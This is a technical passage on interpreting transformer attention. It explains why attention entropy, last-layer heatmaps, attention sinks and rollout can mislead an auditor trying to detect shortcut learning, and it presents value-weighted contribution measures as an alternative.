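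Averaging the entropies has its own weakness, because one narrow head hardly affects the result. In an image model with 196 patches, suppose eleven heads attend evenly to all patches and one attends to a single patch. Their average entropy is the same as that of a head attending evenly to about 126 patches. If a shortcut runs through the narrow head, the average shows little sign of it.

### Healthy and shortcut-trained models can have either

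Narrow attention is appropriate when the answer depends on one part of the input. One example is the text "Marta's flight leaves at 14:20 from gate B7. Her sister is driving her to the airport. Marta should go to gate". A language model has to retrieve "B7" to continue it correctly, so a head at the last token can appropriately put nearly all its attention weight there.

A shortcut can produce a row of the same shape. For example, if many film reviews in a training set end with a score such as "9/10", a classifier trained to judge their tone can learn to use only the score. It would then label a review negative if the review praised the film but ended with a mistyped "1/10". The one-layer parity models that attended almost entirely to the largest integer are a measured example of such a shortcut.

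Other tasks need wide attention. Suppose a model has to decide whether five votes contain more ayes than noes, and the value vector at each vote holds +1 for an aye and −1 for a no. An attention row that weights the five votes equally averages these numbers. With three ayes and two noes the average is 0.2, which is positive, so the ayes have the majority. A head that attended to only one vote would often give the wrong answer.

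But a shortcut can also be spread over the whole input. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients with a portable machine whose images are slightly grainier everywhere. A head could recognise the machine by averaging the graininess of all the patches, and its map would be as even as that of the head that counts votes. The blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues planted are a similar cue with no single location. A model may also use a shortcut without giving it a high attention weight, as the one-layer parity models that used the first integer apparently did, perhaps through their embeddings.

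The width of attention alone cannot separate a healthy model from a shortcut-trained one, but it does limit what a single head can pass on in one step. If a row gives 0.987 of its attention to one token, the head's output is close to that token's value vector, transformed by the output matrix, unless the other value vectors are very large. A model with one layer and one head would then find it very hard to follow a rule that depends equally on every input. This is why narrow attention was informative in the smallest parity models.

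Width is less informative in a deeper model, because the position a narrow head attends to may already hold information from the rest of the input, and later layers may not use most of what a wide head collects. Inferring anything about the rule from width requires knowing how many tokens the intended rule needs, how many the suspected shortcut needs, and how much earlier layers have mixed information between positions. For the film reviews, the intended rule needs most of the prose and the shortcut needs one score, so narrow attention would at least be a reason to test whether the model relies on the score. For the flight, a model that follows the intended rule and one that copies the last gate number in the text would both attend to "B7", so width would not distinguish them.

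### Narrow attention need not be local or confident

A narrow row does not always read from nearby tokens, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. They studied Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with eight billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. For each token the model wrote, they averaged the attention weights over all heads in layer 20 and computed the normalised entropy. In each response, they compared the 20 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy with the 20 per cent with the highest.

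The narrow group reached the same share of the attention weight with far fewer positions, as expected, but those positions were slightly farther away on average than the wide group's. This makes sense for mathematics, where a late step may need just one number from the start of the problem.

When Li and colleagues sorted the tokens by raw entropy instead, the wide group attended to more distant positions. Sorting this way tends to fill the wide group with tokens late in a response, which have more positions to attend to, including more distant ones. The gap was much smaller when they used only the first 512 tokens of each response. Whether narrow attention looked local or distant therefore depended on whether they adjusted for length.

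Attention entropy was also a poor measure of how unsure the model was about its next word. Across 97,995 tokens, its correlation with the entropy of the next-token prediction was −0.19, so each measure accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" often had uncertain predictions but narrow attention, while words such as "divide" and "minus" were often predictable but had wide attention.

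Li and colleagues averaged over heads before they computed entropy, so their wide group may include tokens for which each head attended narrowly but different heads attended to different places. They caution that attention entropy does not measure how important a token is, and their training experiments support this. A model trained only on the narrow tokens learned steadily but averaged 31.7 over four mathematics benchmarks, against 34.4 for a model trained on all tokens. When only the wide tokens were used, five of eight training runs collapsed. The other three averaged 12.3 on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, against 5.8 for training on all tokens. Because this average leaves out the collapsed runs, it does not show that training on wide tokens is a better method, but it does suggest that wide attention isn't just noise.

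### Wide attention, hard problems and failure

Some evidence suggests that attention widens when a problem is hard. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured attention entropy in six language models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 200 reasoning problems per model. The correlations between difficulty and entropy, averaged over heads and layers, ranged from −0.41 to −0.48.

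Usama and Chang found that attention was wider on harder problems. They call this a "negative correlation between attention entropy and problem difficulty" because they scored difficulty as the number of models, out of 14, that answered a problem correctly, so a high score marks an easy problem.

A correlation of this size accounts for about 17 to 23 per cent of the variation, and some of that may have nothing to do with difficulty. The paper's entropy formula does not adjust for length, so if the harder problems were also longer, they would have had higher entropy even with equally selective attention. The full set of 800 problems came from four benchmarks, covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. If the 200 problems were a mixture of these, differences between the benchmarks could also have produced a correlation. Normalising entropy for length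 and measuring the correlation within each benchmark would address both concerns.

Usama and Chang propose that wide attention makes different models compute similar things, because a head that attends evenly to the whole input produces little more than an average of it. In their data, the internal vectors of different models were more alike on hard problems (a similarity score of 0.897) than on easy ones (0.830). On mathematics problems, however, they were less alike on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic allows fewer ways of reaching a right answer, but acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. They also describe the entropy analysis as correlational. Wide attention might contribute to failure, or hard problems might just require information from more of the text.

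Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Context Misleads* that a model may need wide attention to gather enough context, so wide attention need not mean confusion. They studied coherence illusions, in which a text seems to make sense only because it mentions a matching word earlier. In one of their Dutch stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple. The next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent because she had not eaten an apple before, but people tend to read past the error more easily than when the earlier text mentions only pears. All ten language models they tested showed a similar effect, giving "apple" a higher probability when the story had already mentioned an apple.

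They then computed each head's entropy at the word "again" in a medium-sized Dutch version of GPT-2, and compared the two incoherent versions of the stories, with and without the misleading apple. Most of the heads whose width differed were in the second half of the network. The researchers took the 25 heads with the largest differences in either direction and set their value vectors to zero while keeping the attention weights. This left the model's probability for "apple" about the same in stories that had mentioned only pears, but changed it in the other three versions.

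Takmaz and colleagues conclude that these heads probably track the link between "again" and the earlier event. A simpler explanation may be that the heads just make repeated words more likely, since the three versions that changed are exactly those in which "apple" had already appeared. In either case, comparing widths helped the researchers choose which heads to test, but only the change in the model's predictions gave information about what the heads did.

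A model can also succeed or fail with almost the same width of attention. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles where the model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They examined attention on two puzzles that the models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attention entropy in each layer was nearly the same after either kind of training.

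A second model, T5Gemma, showed a large difference. After training on large grids, its entropy fell to about 1 in the final layers, or about three tokens. After training on small grids, it stayed between 4.6 and 6.3 through much of the network, or roughly 100 to 540 tokens. These results show that the same change from failure to success can narrow one model's attention and leave another's almost unchanged. They cannot establish a general pattern, because they cover only two puzzles and measure a different type of attention in each model. Nishat and colleagues note that lower entropy means more concentrated attention, "not better reasoning".

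### Training recipes can change width without a planted shortcut

Comparing two heatmaps raises a further problem if the models had different training recipes. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained small Vision Transformers with eight layers and eight heads per layer in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*. They kept the architecture and optimiser fixed and tried every combination of three common techniques on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

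CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. AutoAugment changes the geometry and colours of the images. Label smoothing replaces a fully certain label with a slightly less certain one. The researchers measured how each patch attended to the 64 patches in the image and averaged the results over 5,000 test images. The table gives the normalised entropy of each model's narrowest head and the corresponding effective number of patches.

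| Techniques used | Test accuracy | Lowest normalised entropy of any head | Effective number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 0.551 | 9.9 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.635 | 14.0 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.763 | 23.9 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.644 | 14.6 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.096 | 1.5 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.106 | 1.6 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.054 | 1.3 |
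| All three | 63.4% | 0.047 | 1.2 |

Every model trained with CutMix had a head that read from fewer than two patches on average, while no head in the models trained without it read from fewer than about ten. Adding only CutMix gave almost the same accuracy as adding only AutoAugment, but the narrowest head had an effective number of 1.5 with CutMix and 23.9 with AutoAugment. Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces a model to recognise objects from parts of an image, which encourages heads in the early layers to specialise in small regions. In the model trained with all three techniques, the narrowest head also read from very close patches, unlike the tokens with narrow attention in Qwen3.

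Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could change with another seed. The effect of CutMix is less likely to be due to chance, because all four models trained with it have narrower attention than all four trained without it. If CutMix made no difference, that split would occur about once in 70 times. The experiment that tested the techniques separately used only CIFAR-100. On two other image sets, the full recipe, with all three kinds of technique, also made early attention more local than the plain recipe did, but by much less.

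All eight models learned from the same photographs, which contained no planted shortcuts. The models may still have picked up different natural shortcuts, but the researchers did not test for this. The width of attention varied with the training technique and did not follow accuracy.

An auditor who treats narrow attention as a sign of a shortcut could suspect the wrong model. Suppose a researcher trains one model on photographs with a marked corner, then tries to train a healthy one by adding CutMix, which sometimes pastes over the mark. CutMix may well give the healthy model narrower heads in its early layers than the shortcut-trained model has.

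This problem may affect last-layer heatmaps less, since the deeper layers had similar attention widths under the plain and full recipes in the CIFAR-100 experiment. However, these heatmaps usually show the classification token's row, and Santiago Toledo and Martínez excluded that token, so the result may not apply to them.

The cleanest comparison keeps the training recipe fixed and changes only how often the shortcut holds in the training data, as Chou and Hoang did with the shortcut ratio. If the two models were trained with different recipes, a researcher can train several more models with each recipe on data without the shortcut. The difference in attention width between these two groups is the baseline for judging the difference between the original models.

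## Why attention weight differs from contribution

Entropy and side-by-side heatmaps both describe attention weights. A position's contribution, meaning what it adds to the head's output or to the model's score, also depends on the length and direction of its value vector.

### Where a head reads and what it passes on

Elhage and colleagues divide each attention head into two circuits. The query–key circuit sets the attention weights, and the output–value circuit, which combines the value and output matrices, determines what the head outputs.

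"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" explains the difference between attention weight and contribution with a thought experiment. A model runs once while every head's attention weights are recorded, then runs again with those weights held fixed. In the paper's simplified transformers, which have no feed-forward layers, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. A heatmap shows only the weights recorded in the first run.

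"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives the example of a head that completes English phrases. Suppose the head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and that reading "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the head passes on the same content from "keep" in both places, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The heatmap shows the attention to "keep" but doesn't show which words the head promotes.

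The two circuits are mathematically separate, but training may couple them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified copy of an attention layer that could learn jointly what information to move and where to move it. Its components were somewhat easier to interpret than those of versions that fixed the information first. The researchers took this as a sign that the two circuits are coupled, but they describe the work as preliminary. If they are right, knowing where a head reads would make it easier to guess what it passes on, but the guess would still need checking against the value vectors.

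### Two worked examples

For a head in the last layer, one can roughly express contributions in units of the model's score. Let $u$ be the direction that the final classifier uses to score one class. Leaving aside normalisation and the last feed-forward part, the head adds

$$u \cdot o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(u \cdot W_O v_j)$$

to that score. The term in brackets is what position $j$ would add if it had all the weight.

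Suppose token A has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value worth 0.1 to the score, while token B has a weight of 0.1 and a value worth 5. Once weighted, A adds 0.09 to the score and B adds 0.5, so B supplies 85 per cent of the total with a ninth of A's weight.

Value vectors can also oppose each other, as in this second example:

| Token | Attention weight | Worth of its value | Contribution to the score |
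|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | +2 | +0.90 |
| B | 0.45 | −2 | −0.90 |
| C | 0.10 | +1 | +0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | +0.10 |

The contributions of tokens A and B cancel, so the head's total equals the contribution of C, the faintest token in the heatmap. But if a researcher sets A's value vector to zero and keeps the weights, the total drops from +0.10 to −0.80, which may be enough to change the decision. If the researcher sets both A's and B's value vectors to zero, the total stays at +0.10. The effect of removing a token therefore depends on what else the researcher removes with it, even when every contribution is known.

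### Why heads put weight on tokens with little content

The largest gaps between weight and contribution occur at attention sinks. These sinks arise because softmax makes every attention row sum to 1, even when nothing in the input is relevant to the head.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all 100 tokens in a row score −8, each gets a weight of 0.01, the same as if they all scored +8. When no token matches, a head therefore cannot exclude them all by giving them low scores. It would still average 100 irrelevant value vectors and add the result to the residual stream.

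A model can avoid this by learning to give one token a high score and a value vector close to zero. If the other 99 tokens score 0, a score of about 6.8 gives that token 90% of the weight, and the head's output shrinks to about a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the first token of a text as absorbing the spare weight, with a value vector near zero because the token has little meaning.

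The first token has this role in language models because every later position can read it. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *From Attention to Activation*. In a medium-sized GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the first token received 52 per cent of all attention. The researchers then trained a GPT-2 model in which the first ten tokens could all read one another. A sink still formed, but at the fifth token.

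They also trained two small GPT-2 models that differed only in the softmax. One used the standard formula, and the other added 1 to the denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the query–key score. The weights can now sum to less than 1. In the row where all 100 tokens score −8, they sum to about 0.03. The first token's share of attention fell from 46 per cent in the standard model to 4 per cent in the modified one, and Kaul and colleagues report no loss of performance. This drop is good evidence that the sum-to-one rule causes most of the first token's dominance.

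A sink formed even without position encodings, the signals that tell a model where each token stands, so they are not required for one. But they may strengthen the effect, since the first token's share was 17 per cent with them and 10 per cent without.

Sinks fall on different tokens in other transformers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists separator and classification tokens in older language models such as BERT, first tokens and punctuation-like delimiters in newer ones, and background patches in Vision Transformers. These tokens plausibly become sinks because a model loses little by giving up their content. A separator appears in almost every input, and a patch of plain sky usually resembles its neighbours.

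Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that many of BERT's heads attend to delimiter tokens. Kaul and colleagues cite them for the idea that such a head is effectively doing nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring value vectors as well as attention weights, and later papers credit them with showing that delimiter tokens have small value vectors.

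Su and colleagues trace the formal description of attention sinks to 2023 work by Xiao and colleagues on language models that process continuous streams of text. Such a model has to drop old text from memory, and Xiao and colleagues' remedy was to keep the first tokens. In vision, Darcet and colleagues introduced registers, extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Registers take much of the attention weight that would otherwise go to background patches, which makes the patch heatmap cleaner.

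### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

A bright stripe in an attention grid, where almost every position attends to the same token, can come from a sink of the kind just described. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show that it can also come from a head that sends real content to every position. They call any position that draws disproportionate attention a sink, whatever information it supplies, while Su and colleagues use the term only if the position is also uninformative.

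Fesser and colleagues use the value vectors to distinguish heads that do nothing from heads that broadcast. If a head does nothing, its sink must have a short value vector. For example, if the sink gets at least 0.95 of the weight, no value vector is longer than 1, and the head's output is no longer than 0.1, their bound limits the sink's value vector to a length of about 0.16. If the head broadcasts, the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, and all the positions that attend to it receive nearly the same vector.

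Both kinds appeared in DINOv2, a family of large Vision Transformers trained without labels. In its largest model, sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in the deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same update at every position. The sinks also moved with depth, from the classification token in early layers to patches in later ones. A heatmap from a late layer is therefore especially likely to contain bright patches that act as sinks.

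The researchers then changed the value vectors at the sinks. At do-nothing sinks, setting the value vector to zero barely changed the model's final patch vectors, but replacing it with an ordinary value changed them considerably. At broadcasting sinks, setting the value vector to zero had a large effect. Replacing it with the sink's value from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value.

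This last result suggests that much of what these sinks broadcast is the same for every image. A sink patch can therefore have a large weight and a large contribution, yet reveal little about why the model treated one image differently from another.

Recent papers disagree about whether sinks are a defect. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a softmax model needs a sink for tasks in which a head must act when a trigger appears and otherwise stay inactive. On this view, penalising attention to the first token may damage the computation without removing the need for a sink. The modified softmax that Kaul and colleagues used avoids this problem because it allows a head to attend to nothing.

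Attention sinks may not all have the same cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them to a set of components in GPT-2-style models, but notes that other models develop sinks despite lacking one or another of these components. A remedy that works in one architecture may therefore fail in another.

Gating, a remedy from 2025, lets each head learn to scale down its output, so the head no longer needs a sink to do nothing. Fesser and colleagues trained large Vision Transformers with and without it. Gating reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate route for sharing information across the whole image reduced broadcasting sinks to 0.53. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, both kinds of sink were still present, and most of the sink weight had moved onto the registers.

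A model with a cleaner heatmap is not necessarily more accurate. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the model with the separate route but no gating had the fewest broadcasting sinks and the lowest score, 54.9 per cent. The ordinary model scored 60.2 per cent, the gated model 61.0 and the model with both changes 60.6.

### Measures that include the value vector

The simplest correction, proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues, is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. This handles most sinks and the first worked example. In the second example, it gives A and B 0.90 each and C 0.10, so it misses that A and B cancel.

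Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector after the output matrix has transformed it, and let $o_i$ be the output at position $i$. The contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector and its alignment with the output. A position whose value vector points against the output gets a negative contribution, and the contributions from all positions sum to 1. For a single head whose output is just the number in the second example, the contributions of A, B and C are +9, −9 and +1. The first two are large because the output is small compared with the weighted values that were added to produce it.

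The main version of Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure compares each position in each head with the combined output of all heads in the layer, so it also accounts for differences between heads. A token can dominate a head that adds very little to the layer, yet an ordinary heatmap gives that head's row the same total weight as any other.

They tested the measure on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. At each layer they ranked the tokens by importance, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. If a ranking is good, predictions should get much worse when the top tokens are zeroed but only slightly worse when the bottom ones are. They compared the absolute value of the contribution weight with the raw attention weight and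 with two measures that add only the length of the value vector.

On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, contribution weights gave the best ranking for every model and removal rate, and raw attention weights gave the worst. Adding length helped, and adding direction brought the largest further improvement. Cunningham and Muça Cirone present the margins as curves and give no summary figure for their size. In tests on question-answering and language tasks, Llama-3.1-8B also kept its original accuracy at higher removal rates when contribution weights were used to choose which tokens to drop.

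The result is fairly robust, but when the researchers ranked tokens across all layers together, the advantage was smaller than in the main experiment and held in most conditions instead of all. They also protected attention sinks from removal in the main tests, which affects what counts as importance.

When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be removed, dropping the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. A ranking does well on this test if it finds tokens the model needs, so the result should count in favor of attention weights. But they count it as a failure because sinks carry almost no meaning. Their interpretation makes sense for someone who wants to know which words a model drew on. However, the models clearly rely on sinks too, so the tests support contribution weights as a measure of which meaningful tokens matter, not of reliance in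 general.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports that attention weight alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in contribution among tokens after the first. Multiplying the weight by length raised this to 58 per cent, and multiplying it by direction instead raised it to 83 per cent. For the first token, attention weight accounted for only 8 per cent. Because the three factors define the contribution, these figures do not independently check the measure, but they show how much a heatmap omits.

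On average, the first token in Llama-3.1-8B had 0.708 of the attention weight and 0.142 of the contribution. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper gives identical results for a model with three billion parameters, which may be a copying error. According to the paper, adding direction always lowers the first token's share further than length alone, but in the smallest model the share rose from 0.147 with length alone to 0.243 with direction added.

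The paper finds that the small value vector of the first token (the sink) still matters. Other tokens' value vectors tend to point in a shared direction, and the sink's points slightly away from it, so the sink can cancel the combined contribution of many small attention weights. In a one-dimensional example where the sink has a value of −0.2 and the other tokens average +1, a sink weight of 0.83 brings the head's output to about zero. If the sink's value were exactly zero, the output would be 0.17.

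When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions steadily got worse. Fesser and colleagues found that zeroing a do-nothing sink had little effect, but they studied vision models, and small effects may add up over the 29 layers changed in Llama. A token's low contribution at one head is therefore weak evidence that it can be removed safely.

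Contribution weights have two further limits as explanations of a decision. They measure a token's contribution to the output of one layer, which later layers may not use. They also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't count a token's influence on where the head attends as part of that token's contribution.

### Attention weights can carry the label

In an extreme case, the attention weights themselves encode the answer. To show this in a small experiment, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, trained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The attention layer could attend only to these four tokens and the first five tokens of the review, but the query that set the attention weights was computed from the whole review.

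The four added tokens were the same in every review, so their content could not reveal whether a review was positive. If attention weights marked useful evidence, these tokens should have received very little attention. The table shows their share of the attention on the training data, averaged over ten runs.

| Network after the attention layer | Reviews | "A" | "B", "C" and "D" | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
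| Simple sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| Simple sum | Negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| Recurrent convolutional network | Positive | 16.1% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| Recurrent convolutional network | Negative | 1.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

The meaningless tokens received an average of 81 per cent of the attention across the two classes in the first model and 51 per cent in the second. In the second model, they received only 17 per cent on positive reviews, so the claim that they drew more than half the attention does not hold for every group.

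The query already held information about the whole review, so the attention layer could select "A" for a positive review and the other three tokens for a negative one. The next part of the model only had to detect which had been selected. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. They suggest that the models consistently selected "A" for positive reviews because its fixed word vector was slightly closer to "good" than to "bad".

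A value-weighted measure would not solve this problem. In the model with a simple sum, most of the vector for a positive review came from "A", so the measure would correctly assign "A" a large contribution. But the evidence that the review was positive came from other words, which affected the output by changing the attention weights. To find those words, a researcher would have to change words in the review and let the model recompute its attention weights.

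Bai and colleagues propose a remedy that removes the incentive to encode the answer this way. They first train the later part of the model with random attention weights, which carry no information about the label, then freeze that part and train only the attention layer. Because the later part never learned to read a label from the pattern of weights, the attention layer has to select tokens whose content is useful.

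This is an older result on small models with a single attention layer, and the experiment's design left them few useful tokens to read. It shows that attention weights can encode a label, but not how often this happens in large transformers. The conditions for it exist there, because by the later layers a query usually contains information from much of the input.

### One head can attend for unrelated reasons

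A heatmap also doesn't show why a head gave a token a large weight. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic for examining heads across many texts. The researchers used it on an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's models. Earlier work had found that this head helps the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one.

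Across a wider range of texts, the same head also attended from the second token of a year to the first. The model splits 1776, for example, into "1" and "776". The head also attended between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's queries, keys and outputs for the three cases fell into separate groups, which suggests that the behaviours differ inside the head, not just in the text. A strong weight on a nearby token could therefore reflect any of the three behaviours, but someone who tested the head only on line breaks would know of only one.

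Even a correct description of a head's behaviour can be incomplete. The examples suggested that the head joined the parts of every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues varied the year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

A large weight between two tokens does not necessarily mean that they belong together, either. Luger and colleagues tested another head on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

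In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The heatmap showed only attention to "a", although the head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries.

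## Why the last layer is not a map of the input

The word "a" drew attention in the Zambia text because an earlier head had added information at its position. This happens at most positions in a deep transformer. A last-layer attention weight refers to a position, and by that layer the vector there can hold information from many other tokens.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) distinguish attention to the vectors inside a model from attention to the input tokens. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In the examples they displayed, attention was almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that repeated mixing had left similar information at every position, so it no longer mattered much which position a head attended to.

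### A two-token example

Suppose an image has only two patches. Patch A shows a skin lesion and patch B shows a hospital's stamp, which is a shortcut. The model has two layers, and its classifier takes the final vector at A's position. That position attends as follows:

| Layer | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (last) | 1 | 0 |

The last-layer heatmap is bright on the lesion (A) and dark on the stamp (B), which makes the model appear to ignore the stamp even though layer 1 already copied the stamp's content into the vector at A's position. If the heads pass vectors on unchanged and the model has no feed-forward parts, that vector is $x_A + x_B$ after layer 1. Layer 2 adds this mixture to itself, which gives $2x_A + 2x_B$, so the classifier receives as much from the stamp as from the lesion.

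Even if the last layer added nothing, the residual stream would still carry $x_A + x_B$ to the classifier.

### What else reaches the answer

In a Vision Transformer with twelve layers, each layer adds to the classification token's vector twice, once from its attention part and once from its feed-forward part, for a total of 24 additions before the vector reaches the classifier. A last-layer heatmap shows the attention weights behind one of these additions. It does not show the other 23, which reach the classifier through the residual stream.

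The feed-forward parts can also change what a position holds. Before the last attention layer, they may combine information from two patches into a feature that neither patch had alone, such as "a lesion beside a stamp". One cannot say how much of that feature belongs to each patch. After the last attention layer, one more feed-forward part can amplify or cancel the heads' output.

### When the last layer is a good place to look

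The last layer is still worth examining because no later head can move its results to other tokens. Its heads add to the vector that the classifier uses, with only a feed-forward part and normalisation in between, so a researcher can estimate their direct effect on the score. In a Vision Transformer that classifies from the classification token, only that token's row in each last-layer head can affect the answer, whereas any of the 197 rows might matter in earlier layers.

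The case for reading last-layer attention as a map of the input is strongest when the last-layer heads contribute much of the score that decides the answer and each position still holds mainly its own token. A one-layer model fully meets the second condition. In Chou and Hoang's one-layer parity models, the head read a vector at each integer's position that no other integer had yet influenced, so a weight on a position was also a weight on one integer.

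The attention figure covers only the final position's rows. In the two-layer models, another position could copy information from the largest integer in the first layer, and the final position could read that copy in the second. A low figure therefore does not rule out that the model used the largest integer.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing attention back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of an input token reaches a later position, it multiplies the weights along each path between them and adds up the paths. Matrix multiplication does this for all tokens at once:

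$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right)$$

Here $A^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, usually averaged over heads. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own vector. Halving the sum makes every row add up to 1 again.

In the two-token example, let B attend only to itself in both layers. The last layer's matrix is then the identity, and rollout gives

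$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row, for A, gives one half to each token, which is correct here. Rollout shows the stamp, which the last-layer map does not.

Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes instead of as proportions. It computes the largest amount that could flow between a position in a late layer and one input token. Along a single path, the narrowest pipe sets the limit, so a path with a weight of 0.5 in each of two layers counts as 0.5 under flow but 0.25 under rollout. In the two-token example, both methods give one half to each token.

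Flow takes much more computation than rollout. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimates, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the computation by 100 for rollout and by 10,000 for flow. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, rejects flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token in a sentence with an "unknown" marker, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the tokens twice, once by this effect and once by the attention they received from the classification token. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings.

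| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, both methods did far better than raw attention, which scored 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.39 across sentences. On many sentences, then, the last-layer map ranked the tokens no better than chance. But raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69, about the same as either method at the last layer. This fits the mixing explanation, since in the first layer each position still represents only its own token. It also means that, for this small model, the first layer's map would have worked almost as well as rollout.

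The advantage shrank in a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema repeated the comparison on 100 examples with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which they used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They measured importance by gradients instead of by replacing tokens. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, compared with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 for the small verb model on the same measure.

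### What rollout and flow still ignore

Both methods use only attention weights, so they leave out the value vectors, the output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward parts. If the layer 1 head in the two-token example shrank the stamp's content to a tenth before passing it on, the classifier would receive ten times as much from the lesion as from the stamp, but rollout would still assign one half to each. The fixed share for the residual stream is also an assumption, because a head's output may be much longer or shorter than the vector it is added to.

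Neither method uses the model's answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as a close readout of how a Vision Transformer routes information to its classification token, but notes that it works the same way whichever class scores highest. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, rollout gives the same map to explain why the model answered "dog" and why it didn't answer "cat".

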